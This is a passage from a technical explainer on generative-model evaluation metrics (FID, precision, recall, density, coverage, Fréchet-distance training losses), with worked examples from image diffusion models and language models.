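| C: as B, with one regularisation penalty 100 times weaker | 10.34 | a further shift towards precision |
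| D: without progressive growing | 6.14 | both lower |
| E: random shifts of the images shown to the discriminator | 4.27 | higher precision, lower recall |
| F: without instance normalisation | 4.16 | higher recall |

The discriminator is the second of a GAN's two networks. The layer removed in B helps it detect when a batch of images varies too little. Progressive growing means training on small images first and gradually raising the resolution.

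Configurations B and C have the worst FID of the six, although they shifted the balance towards realistic faces. Configuration D has a better FID than both, even though its precision and recall are worse than the standard version's. Someone who wanted realistic portraits and didn't mind losing variety would have discarded the wrong models by following FID. Configuration E is an exception, since its FID improved slightly even though it gained precision and lost recall.

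The gaps between A, E and F are small. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw FID change by as much as 14 per cent between consecutive training iterations, while FIDs of 4.16 and 4.43 differ by only about 6 per cent. Researchers usually deal with this noise by saving many snapshots and keeping the one with the lowest FID, which in these experiments tended to have high recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues instead kept the whole Pareto front of snapshots and did not choose a single one.

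### Guidance strength in diffusion models

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the finished image. With classifier-free guidance, the most common kind, the network makes two predictions, $D_1$ with the user's prompt and $D_0$ without it, and combines them:

$$D_w = D_0 + w\,(D_1 - D_0)$$

At w = 1 the result is the prediction with the prompt. A larger w overshoots it. If the predicted brightness of a pixel is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, w = 4.5 gives 0.95.

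Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tried 42 guidance scales from 1 to 14 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. They generated 10,000 images at each scale from the captions of real photographs and found that the best scale depended on which score they used.

| Guidance scale | Reason for the choice | FID | Precision (Inception features) | Fréchet distance (DINOv2 features) |
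|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guidance | 21.20 | 0.464 | 388.5 |
| 1.6 | lowest FID | 13.40 | 0.623 | 251.4 |
| 2.4 | lowest DINOv2 distance | 15.60 | 0.678 | 227.1 |
| 3.5 | highest Inception precision | 18.88 | 0.694 | 233.1 |
| 4.5 | published setting | 20.58 | 0.685 | 242.4 |
| 11.5 | best match between image and caption | 23.26 | 0.614 | 280.5 |

DINOv2 is a newer image network than Inception. The FIDs at scales 1 and 4.5 are close, but precision rises from 0.464 to 0.685 and recall falls from 0.612 to 0.461. Sajjadi and colleagues found a similar near-tie in 2018, but between two models rather than two settings of one model.

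The result depends on the feature space, however. With DINOv2 features, guidance raises precision from 0.542 to 0.744 and recall slightly, from 0.524 to 0.555, so the unguided model is worse on both measures. It isn't obvious which set of features measures variety better. Guidance improves precision with either set, but whether it reduces variety at this setting is less certain.

Human judges preferred stronger guidance than the setting that gives the best FID. In an informal blind study by Backour and colleagues, 41 people cast 1,458 votes on pairs of images made from the same caption. Images made at a guidance scale of 4.14 had a rating of 1048, and those made at the FID-optimal 1.6 had 874, which means the former would win about 73 per cent of the time. But each vote compared only one image from each setting. A judge can't tell from one image whether the model's other images look much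 like it, so preference tests of this design measure fidelity but barely detect diversity.

Other sweeps show the same trade, but the scale with the lowest FID depends on the model and the number of sampling steps. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) covers scales from 1.5 to 5 on ImageNet. Precision rose and recall fell with every increase, but the lowest FID came at 3.0 with four sampling steps and at 1.5 with eight. In *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026), the lowest FID came at 3.0 for a smaller model and 2.3 for a larger one. That sweep stopped at 3.0, so the smaller model's true optimum may be higher. When researchers tune each model for its own lowest FID, they generally compare models at different settings.

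Very strong guidance can also damage the images. Backour and colleagues tested EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet generator, with autoguidance, in which $D_0$ comes from a weaker model instead of leaving out the prompt. Raising the scale from 2.05 to 9.45 cut Inception precision from 0.751 to 0.432, while recall rose slightly from 0.737 to 0.766. Variety probably did not grow, since scattered outliers can inflate recall, as Naeem and colleagues warned. Both scores fell when measured with DINOv2 features.

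The reason guidance reduces variety is not settled. The usual explanation is that guidance samples from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, but Backour and colleagues cite work showing that it does not sample from that distribution. They propose that each prediction contains a small error that is similar for similar inputs, and that guidance enlarges this error, so neighbouring samples move the same way and end up as the same kind of image.

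They tested the idea on a toy distribution built from 1,000 ImageNet pictures, for which the correct answer at every step can be calculated. They added errors that were as similar between neighbouring inputs as those they had measured in trained networks. The resulting samples had 0.91 times the likelihood of real ones but only 0.47 times the coverage. This supports the mechanism in a synthetic setting, though other causes may also contribute in a full text-to-image model.

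The loss of diversity is at least partly avoidable. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered recall, but choosing the starting noise more carefully gave more varied images at every scale.

### Precision above that of real photographs

Scores for real images are a useful baseline for these numbers. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same code to score a large group of ImageNet generators and 50,000 real validation photographs, which are separate from the training images used as the reference.

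| Images | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

VAR-d30's images have higher precision than real photographs, but this does not mean they are more realistic, because precision is also lower when images are unusual. About a quarter of real photographs fail the test because they show an odd angle, a cluttered scene or a rare object, and no reference image is close enough. A perfect generator would make unusual images just as often and have the same precision as real photographs.

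A made-up example shows how a generator could have higher precision than real photographs. Suppose typical photographs pass the precision test 90 per cent of the time and unusual ones 50 per cent of the time. If real photographs have a precision of 0.75, then 62.5 per cent of them are typical, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75. A generator whose images are exactly as good as real ones within each group must make typical images 80 per cent of the time to reach 0.82. Its precision is higher because only 20 per cent of its images are unusual, compared with 37.5 per cent of real photographs.

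High precision doesn't prove that a model traded diversity for fidelity. A generator that copied its training images would also score very high, because every copy would sit at the centre of a reference image's ball. VAR-d30's recall of 0.59, against 0.66 for real photographs, points to lost variety, and guidance may well be part of the cause. BAR-L and RAE-XL score slightly above real photographs on both precision and recall, so the table gives no sign that they made this trade. Nearly all the diffusion models in the table use guidance, but the table doesn't list the guidance scale, so a reader can't tell how much guidance affected each result.

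### Precision and recall for language models

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the nearest-neighbour scores to text. They passed 4,000 human-written and 4,000 generated texts through GPT-2 Large, an older language model, and used its last-layer output for each text as the feature vector. They compressed these vectors with principal component analysis, keeping 90 per cent of the variance, and computed precision and recall with k = 4 nearest neighbours.

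They compared Llama-2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B, Pythia in two sizes and Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama-2. For Llama-2 and Mistral they tested both the pre-trained model, which has only learned to continue text, and the version tuned to follow instructions. Each model continued web articles from their first ten words. Chat models tend to begin with a phrase such as "Sure! Here is", so the researchers put the last of the ten words after the instruction, which made the model continue the article directly.

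The instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their pre-trained counterparts. MAUVE, a single score for generated text, was about the same for both groups. Recall was consistently higher for larger models.

The comparison between model families is less reliable because their sampling temperatures differed. Le Bronnec and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings where they could find them, which meant a temperature of 0.6 for Llama-2, 0.7 for Mistral and 1.0 for Pythia. Any extra variety in Pythia's output could come partly from its higher temperature.

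Low recall also doesn't guarantee high precision. In a second task, the models wrote short biographies, and the reference set was the openings of well-rated Wikipedia articles. With one example in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Mistral kept writing about Marie Curie. Its recall was low, and its precision was also low because scientists are a small part of the reference set. With more examples, the chat models regained a good deal of variety.

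A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or part of a word. Sampling at temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at t = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at t = 2. No probability becomes exactly zero at any temperature above zero, so the support stays the same, and so do exact precision and recall. The effect can appear only in the full precision-recall curve or in estimates from samples.

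Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, found that lowering the temperature usually raised precision and cut recall, but raising it did little for variety, as measured by recall, and eventually reduced it. Grammar and meaning rule out nearly every word at any given point. For a set of programming problems, Verine and colleagues estimated that the plausible next tokens, defined as those making up 90 per cent of the probability, were less than 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary. A high temperature therefore moves probability mostly onto words that don't fit.

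Verine and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a dataset of stories. Standard training gave a precision of 81.4 per cent and a recall of 8.9 per cent. An objective aimed at recall raised recall to 12.6 per cent and left precision almost unchanged at 81.3 per cent, but the MAUVE score, where higher is better, fell from 0.104 to 0.096. Another objective, GOLD, reached a precision of 99.3 per cent with a recall of 0.2 per cent.

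### Where tuning narrows the output

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. The study covers 13 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters each and 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Its main measure is the average distance between the meanings of the answers, which a separate network estimates. This is not recall, because it uses no reference data.

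Olmo 3's "Think" version learns to reason step by step from examples written by two other models. This first stage of training removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity, and the later stages hardly changed the total. The "Instruct" version learns from a broader mixture of sources. It lost 38 per cent in the first stage and another 23 per cent in the second, when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Think finished with 38 per cent of the base model's diversity and Instruct with 34 per cent. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent but were much less accurate.

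More varied wording can hide a loss of diversity in meaning. On creative writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers only. The share of the drop that remained was less than 10 per cent on one programming benchmark, 38 per cent on another, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. Recall handles this better in principle, because it counts only diversity that also occurs in the reference data.

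Researchers disagree about how far language models in general have converged. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions and found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline was too easy to beat because it used answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to resemble each other less than answers to the same question. When they allowed for this, an effect remained, but much of the reported similarity came from the shared question. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity, which makes the narrowing look less permanent than Karouzos and colleagues suggest. The baseline objection applies less to the Olmo 3 results, which compare checkpoints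 on the same prompts.

### Choosing a setting and reporting it

Giving up some diversity for fidelity is often worthwhile. Verine and colleagues point out that precision matters most for code, because it has to run, whereas recall matters more for open-ended creative writing. Variety can be useful even when only one answer is right. Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer school mathematics problems 16 times and took the most common answer. This improved the base model's accuracy by 24 per cent and Think's by only 0.4 per cent, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. Think was still more accurate on a single attempt, at 93 per cent against 56 for the base model, so the gain from voting isn't by itself a reason to prefer the base model.

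A report should give the truncation value, guidance scale or temperature used for each score, along with the number of sampling steps and, for text, the prompt. Scores across a range of settings are better, because they show whether one model beats another at every setting or only at the one its developers chose. If a paper leaves out the settings, it could correctly report an FID of 13.40, a precision of 0.694 and a recall of 0.612 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, even though these scores come from guidance scales of 1.6, 3.5 and 1 and no single setting gives all three.

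## Image generators trained to minimise FID

Tuning guidance for the lowest FID changes one setting and leaves the generator's network unchanged. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues trained the network itself to lower the Fréchet distance. They call the method FD-loss, without the "I" for Inception, because it works with any feature network. Several of the resulting generators make an image in one step and have a lower FID than real photographs.

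### The Fréchet distance as a training loss

Generators are ordinarily trained on a loss computed for each sample. A diffusion model, for example, learns to restore noisy photographs, and its loss is its error on each one. The Fréchet distance cannot be computed for a single image, because it compares the mean and covariance of two collections. It is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how to change each image to lower the distance. But a good estimate takes about 50,000 images, and Yang and colleagues could pass gradients through only 1,024 at a time. Inception's features have 2,048 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from 1,024 images shows no variation in half of the directions in that space.

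Yang and colleagues therefore estimate the statistics from a large pool of recent images and take gradients only from the current batch. In one version they keep a queue of recent feature vectors. In the version they prefer, they keep a running mean $m$ of the feature vectors $\phi(x)$ and a running average $M$ of their products, and update both at every step:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,\overline{\phi(x)}, \qquad M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)\,\overline{\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}}, \qquad \Sigma_Q = M - mm^{\top}$$

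The bars denote averages over the current batch. With β = 0.999, the batch has a weight of one thousandth, and the rest of the estimate is held constant when taking gradients. The target is the fixed mean and covariance of the ImageNet training set. Before training starts, the unmodified generator makes 50,000 images to initialise the running averages.

With a single feature, it is easy to see what this loss does to each image. Let the generated features have mean $m_Q$ and standard deviation $s_Q$, and the real ones $m_P$ and $s_P$. The gradient for a generated image with feature value $y_j$ and weight $w$ in the statistics is

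$$2w\left[(m_Q - m_P) + \frac{s_Q - s_P}{s_Q}\,(y_j - m_Q)\right]$$

Suppose images are compared on a single feature, whose mean and standard deviation are 10 and 2 for real images and 11 and 1 for generated ones. The gradient of FID with respect to a generated image's feature value is then proportional to 0 for an image at 12, 1 for an image at 11 and 3 for an image at 9. Training leaves the image at 12 in place and pushes the other two down, the one at 9 hardest, so the mean falls and the spread grows. Once the mean and standard deviation match those of the real images, the gradient is zero for every image, and training on FID no longer corrects them, whatever they look like.

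The large pool was essential. Yang and colleagues tested the method on pMF-B, the smallest of a family of one-step generators that work directly on pixels. With statistics from the current batch alone, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89, and the running averages lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 did worse than the smaller queue, at 1.22, because many of its features came from images the generator would no longer make.

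### Why FID can fall below the level of real photographs

Yang and colleagues applied the Inception version of the loss to three families of generators in three sizes each. The FIDs started between 1.82 and 3.71 and ended between 0.72 and 0.79. The largest model in each family reached 0.72, while 50,000 real validation photographs score 1.68. One family, JiT, normally needs 50 steps and 200 passes through the network for each image. The middle-sized JiT, run in a single step, had an FID of 291.59 before this training and 0.73 after it.

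An FID of 0.72 doesn't mean the images are more realistic than photographs, because real photographs don't score 0 either. This is partly because of sampling error and partly because the validation photographs differ slightly from the training photographs. The generators' score is even lower than the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues measured for photographs from the training set itself, but a difference that small between two papers may not mean much.

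Unlike a collection of photographs, a generator can be fitted to the reference statistics. FD-loss trains a generator to match the mean and covariance of the ImageNet training set, and evaluators then score it against the same statistics.

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows how much such fitting can lower FID. Two sets of 2,500 real images, compared through their Inception features, had an FID of 19.5, all of it due to sampling. An artificial set of features that fell into two clumps had an FID of 0.003 after it was adjusted to match the mean and covariance of the real sample.

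Losing variety can also lower FID. When Chen moved real features 10 per cent of the way towards their mean, their FID fell slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. Yang and colleagues also generate exactly 50 images per class, which removes some of the chance variation of a random draw and may lower their score further.

### The six-space ratio

Yang and colleagues suspected that a low FID partly reflected the choice of Inception, so they also measured the Fréchet distance in five other networks. These were ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer network of the same general type as Inception), DINOv2, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures), and SigLIP2 and CLIP (both trained to match pictures with captions). Raw distances can't be averaged across networks because their scales differ. Real validation photographs score 56.87 with ConvNeXt and 0.04 with MAE. For each network φ, they therefore divide the generator's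 distance by that of the validation photographs, and then average the six results:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi} = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}, \qquad \mathrm{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\phi}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi}$$

Real validation photographs score exactly 1 on this six-space ratio, and lower is better.

For JiT-B, the smallest JiT model, training on Inception features cut FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened the six-space ratio from 15.65 to 22.48. Inception is one of the six networks, and its ratio fell from about 2.2 to 0.45, so the average over the other five must have risen from about 18 to 27. The two larger JiT models also got worse on the six-space ratio, while the other two families improved moderately. JiT had the harder task of learning to make images in one step instead of 50, and Yang and colleagues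 suggest that Inception alone may not give enough guidance for that.

Training pMF-B with other feature networks in the loss had the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues trained copies of the model for the same length of time and changed only those networks.

| Feature networks in the loss | FID | Six-space ratio |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
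| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| (real validation photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The SigLIP version's FID is more than twice the starting model's, so someone choosing by FID would reject it. But its six-space ratio is less than half the starting model's, and Yang and colleagues found that models trained on the newer networks drew objects with better structure. However, this version was trained on SigLIP, which is also one of the six spaces in the average. The SigLIP ratio fell from 31.03 to 3.61, which accounts for more than half of the improvement in the average. The ratio for CLIP, which no model in the table trained on, fell from 23.30 to 10.84, and this is better evidence that the images improved.

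Yang and colleagues present the six-space ratio as a more robust automatic measure than FID alone, but not as a goal for the field or a replacement for human judgment. They note that it depends on the choice of networks and still compares only means and covariances.

The average also gives most weight to the networks where a model does worst. The best model trained on three networks, pMF-H, has an average ratio of 1.89, about half of which comes from CLIP. Its ratios on Inception, ConvNeXt and MAE are well below 1, so the problem of scoring better than real photographs isn't limited to Inception.

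Yang and colleagues tested how far the Inception-based scores could be raised by training pMF-B to improve both FID and the Inception Score, with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and the six-space ratio rose to 50.66.

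Other researchers have since used the loss. A developer re-ran the three-network version on JiT-B and published the result on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *JiT-B · FD-SIM post-trained (bs1024) · 1-step ImageNet-256*. It reached an FID of 0.944 and a six-space ratio of 5.063, compared with the 1.00 and 5.53 that Yang and colleagues had reported. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) applies the loss to medical images. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) applies it to another one-step generator and reports FID, precision, recall and the six-space ratio together.

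### The human preference study

Yang and colleagues also asked people to judge the images. Each voter saw two grids of nine pictures of the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The interface hid which model had made each grid and randomised which grid appeared on the left. After discarding incomplete and invalid responses, the researchers had 2,929 votes from 17 people. A model's preference score was its share of wins plus half its share of ties.

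Some trials compared a model before and after FD-loss training, using the same starting noise for both grids. Voters preferred the trained version in all three model families. Other trials compared a generator with real validation photographs. The trained pMF-H did best of the generators, but voters still preferred the photographs. pMF-H has a much better FID than the photographs, at 0.77 against 1.68. The photographs have the better six-space ratio, at 1.00 against 1.89, which agrees with the voters' preference.

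All the trained models in the study used the three-network loss, so the study collected no votes on the JiT-B whose FID fell while its six-space ratio rose. Yang and colleagues also ran each generator at the settings that gave its best FID. Backour and colleagues found that people tend to prefer stronger guidance than that, so the original models might have done somewhat better at other settings.

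### What a better feature network can and cannot mend

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) had already listed Inception's poor representation of modern generated images and the formula's false assumption of Gaussian features as separate faults. Replacing Inception can help with the first, and the SigLIP result suggests that it does, since the model with the worst FID looked better than the one with the best. But the formula still compares only the mean and covariance of the features, whichever network produces them.

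FID compares only means and covariances, and *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that shows how weak that comparison is. For real data with any mean and covariance, it places two points along each principal direction of the covariance, one on either side of the mean, each at a distance from the mean equal to the square root of the total variance. Each pair has a probability proportional to the variance in its direction, split equally between its two points. The points have the same mean and covariance as the real data, so the FID is 0.

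For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances of 3 and 1. The total variance is 4, so the points lie at a distance of 2 from the mean. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) get probability 3/8 each, and (0, 2) and (0, −2) get 1/8 each. The first feature then has variance 2 × 3/8 × 4 = 3 and the second has variance 2 × 1/8 × 4 = 1, so these four points have the same mean and covariance as the full dataset. For Inception features, 4,096 points are enough to match the mean and covariance of any dataset.

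Berthet and colleagues tried this with real pictures. They started from 4,096 copies of one image and altered each copy slightly, so that its Inception features moved towards one of the target points. The changes were too small to see, so the collection still looked like one picture repeated 4,096 times, but FID fell to 11.2 per cent of its original value.

Chen ran the corresponding test for realism, starting from random noise and optimising 512 small images only to match the Inception mean and covariance of ImageNet photographs. The optimised images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, against 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. Both scores are high because FID is unreliable with so few images, but the ranking is plainly wrong. Chen found similar reversals with the features of DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, and proved that any distribution with nonzero covariance shares its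 mean and covariance with a different distribution. A better network therefore changes which bad images can get a good score, but it can't prevent all bad images from getting one.

MIND, a measure proposed by Berthet and colleagues, can fix this part of the problem. It projects the real and generated features onto many random lines, sorts both sets of values on each line, and averages the squared differences between values in matching positions. With enough lines, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Altering the copies of one image still cut MIND to 31.1 per cent of its starting value, though it affected FID more.

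A symmetric score cannot show the direction of an error, such as whether generated data vary too little or too much, even with a better network or distance. Chen scaled the spread of real data in Inception features to 0.8 and 1.1 times its original value, and the two FIDs were nearly equal. MIND has the same limitation because swapping the real and generated data does not change its value.

Chen proposes a signed measure that compares how alike the generated images are with how alike the real images are. It is negative when the generated images are more alike and positive when they are less alike. On DiT-XL/2, a large diffusion model, its sign correctly indicated the loss of variety at high guidance.

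### A feature network that trains alongside the generator

In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues gave the name "Fréchet hacking" to cases where the distance that a generator trains on keeps improving while its images, or its distances in other networks, get worse. They demonstrated it by optimising one fixed noise pattern for FID alone and adding it to every image from pMF-B, leaving the generator unchanged. The pattern put visible speckle on the images but improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

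The same thing happened in ordinary training. When JiT-B was trained on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4 per cent between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5 per cent.

Gao and colleagues blame the fixed feature networks, which always miss the same errors. They keep the three fixed networks in the loss and add a fourth, a copy of Inception that continues to learn. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the generator to reduce the Fréchet distances. The second updates the fourth network to increase its own distance between real and generated images, which exposes differences it previously missed. This resembles a GAN, except that the fourth network outputs features instead of a real-or-fake score for each image.

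The fourth network could increase the Fréchet distance without revealing any new difference between real and generated images, because multiplying all its features by a constant c multiplies the distance by c². Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real images always have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. With one feature, the distance becomes $m_Q^2 + (s_Q - 1)^2$, and a constant factor cancels out. Without the rescaling, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

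The held-out ratio, used to test the method, is the average of the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks that the three-network loss doesn't use. For JiT-B, the earlier loss had cut this ratio by 44 per cent, from 15.06 to 8.45, but had cut the six-space ratio by 65 per cent. The six-space ratio therefore overstated the trained model's improvement. Adding the fourth network lowered the held-out ratio to 6.03 and improved FID from 1.00 to 0.79. The gain was much smaller for pMF-H, from 2.69 to 2.50.

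The improvement doesn't come from extra computation. Gao and colleagues got a held-out ratio of 8.71 when they kept the fourth network fixed and 8.63 when they trained with the old loss for the same total time, both slightly worse than before. Adding an ordinary GAN discriminator improved FID to 0.90 but worsened the held-out ratio to 8.90.

In principle, a network that keeps learning can overcome the weakness of comparing only means and covariances. If two distributions differ, some feature has a different mean in each, and the network can learn that feature. In practice it may not, and a held-out ratio of 6.03 is still six times that of real photographs.

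### Would precision and recall have given a warning?

Yang and colleagues report precision and recall for every model before and after training. The scores for the smallest and largest JiT models show whether these two measures would have given readers reason to doubt the fall in FID.

| Images | FID | Six-space ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, original, 50 steps | 3.71 | 15.65 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
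| JiT-B trained on Inception | 0.76 | 22.48 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| JiT-B trained on three networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| JiT-H, original, 50 steps | 1.97 | 7.66 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| JiT-H trained on Inception | 0.72 | 10.18 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| JiT-H trained on three networks | 0.75 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Someone choosing by precision and recall would pick the wrong version of JiT-B. The original has higher precision and lower recall than real photographs, which suggests that it makes mostly typical images. Training on Inception moves both scores to within 0.01 of the real ones, so by these scores the model seems to have recovered the missing variety without losing realism. The version trained on three networks is further from the real values, although its six-space ratio is about a quarter as large.

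Precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76, which is about what real photographs score. It also fell in the models that improved on every Fréchet measure, so the drop alone does not show that the images got worse.

ImageNet papers often compute precision and recall, like FID, from Inception features, which would explain why the scores agree so well. Training a generator to match the mean and covariance of real images' Inception features moves its images towards the real ones in that space, where precision and recall also use nearest-neighbour balls. Computing precision and recall in a network left out of training would be a better test. The 2026 tables give Fréchet distances in several networks but only one pair of precision and recall values per model.

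Precision and recall can still detect faults that FID misses, and FID can detect faults that they miss. Chen measured how often each score distinguished 200 real CIFAR-10 images from 200 others whose features had been altered, using a threshold that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Density, a refinement of precision by Naeem and colleagues, counts how many reference balls contain each generated point.

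| Alteration | FID | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features pulled 5 per cent towards their mean | 8% | 68% | 96% | 18% |
| Two of the ten classes removed | 93% | 10% | 6% | 86% |
| Features shifted in one direction | 67% | 5% | 15% | 10% |

Recall and density detected the slight loss of variety that FID almost always missed. FID and coverage detected the two missing classes in most trials, but recall did so in only one trial in ten, even though it is meant to measure mode dropping. With 200 images, the remaining classes probably lie close enough to the missing ones that the k-nearest-neighbour balls around their generated images cover the real images of the missing classes.

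## Two different point sets that receive perfect scores

In Chen's tests on altered photographs, at least one score detected each alteration in most trials. In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues published an example with two pentagons in which precision, recall, coverage and the Fréchet distance are all perfect, although no generated point matches a real one.

Five reference points lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 unit from the centre. Five generated points lie at the corners of an identical pentagon with the same centre, turned by 36 degrees, so the two sets alternate around one circle. The straight-line distance between two points on this circle separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2). Neighbouring reference points are 72 degrees apart, at a distance of 1.176. Each generated point is 36 degrees from the reference points on either side of it, at a distance of 0.618, and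 the next-nearest reference points are 1.618 away.

With k = 1, every nearest-neighbour ball has a radius of 1.176. Each generated point falls inside the balls around the two reference points beside it, so precision is 1. Swapping the two sets changes nothing, so recall is also 1. Every reference ball contains a generated point, so coverage is 1. Both sets have their mean at the centre and the same covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

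Whether these scores are wrong depends on what the points stand for. If the reference points are a small sample from the whole circle, the generated points are plausible new samples and deserve a good score. If the five corners are the only outcomes that ever occur, the model produced none of them. Vashist and colleagues read the example the second way and call the distributions clearly distinct. The four perfect scores are not strong evidence against this reading, because precision, recall and coverage all use the same kind of ball, and the Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and covariance.

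A rule about allowed positions separates the two sets. Suppose the points are atoms and the reference corners are the only sites an atom may occupy. All five generated atoms break the rule, so validity is 0. Someone who knows the domain has to supply the rule, because it can't be inferred from the ten points alone.

### Outliers, density and coverage

The radius of a ball is the distance to a neighbour, so a point far from all the others gets a very large ball, as the stray point did in the example with nine numbers. To test how much one such point matters, Naeem and colleagues drew real and generated samples from two 64-dimensional bell curves and moved the generated curve away from the real one. Precision and recall fell, as they should. With one outlier added to the real data, precision began to rise again as the generated points moved into the outlier's ball. With one added to the generated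 data instead, the outlier's ball grew as the other generated points moved away, until it enclosed real points and recall rose.

They found the same effect in StyleGAN images. They set aside the most isolated generated images, about one for every ten others, and then gradually put them back. These images were more distorted than the rest, but adding them raised recall by more than 11 per cent on celebrity faces and 15 per cent on bedrooms.

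Naeem and colleagues designed density to replace precision and coverage to replace recall. Both use balls around the reference points only. With the same notation as before,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\text{ for some } j\right]$$

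A generated point passes the precision test if it lands in just one outlier's ball, but that adds only 1/k to its density. Coverage rose by less than 2 per cent when the distorted StyleGAN images were put back in. It also fell steadily as the researchers increased the share of zeros in a set of handwritten digits, while recall did not change until zeros made up over 90 per cent.

Coverage has a known value for a perfect generator. Take one reference point and rank all the other points, real and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball contains no generated point only if the k nearest are all real. When the real and generated samples come from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so

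$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \prod_{l=1}^{k}\frac{N-l}{M+N-l}$$

With large sets of equal size, the expected coverage of a perfect generator is close to $1 - 1/2^k$, regardless of the distribution or its number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues therefore recommend k = 5 with 10,000 samples in each set, which gives a coverage of about 0.97. The expected density of a perfect generator is exactly 1. They found no such formula for precision and recall, which were 0.68 and 0.67 for two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution.

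Density has no upper limit, which is its main weakness. In the pentagon example, each generated point falls in two balls, so density is 2, twice what a perfect generator should get. Vashist and colleagues report 2.5 because their layout slightly enlarges the second pentagon and adds a sixth generated point at the centre. That point is 1 unit from every reference point, so it falls in all five balls, bringing the total to 15 memberships for six points. It contributes the most to the score even though it is the generated point farthest from any real one.

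*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example in which three generated points have individual densities of 3/2, 3/2 and 0. The average is a perfect 1 even though one point lies outside every ball. The paper also traces a density of 2.47 for one CIFAR-10 generator to outliers among the real photographs.

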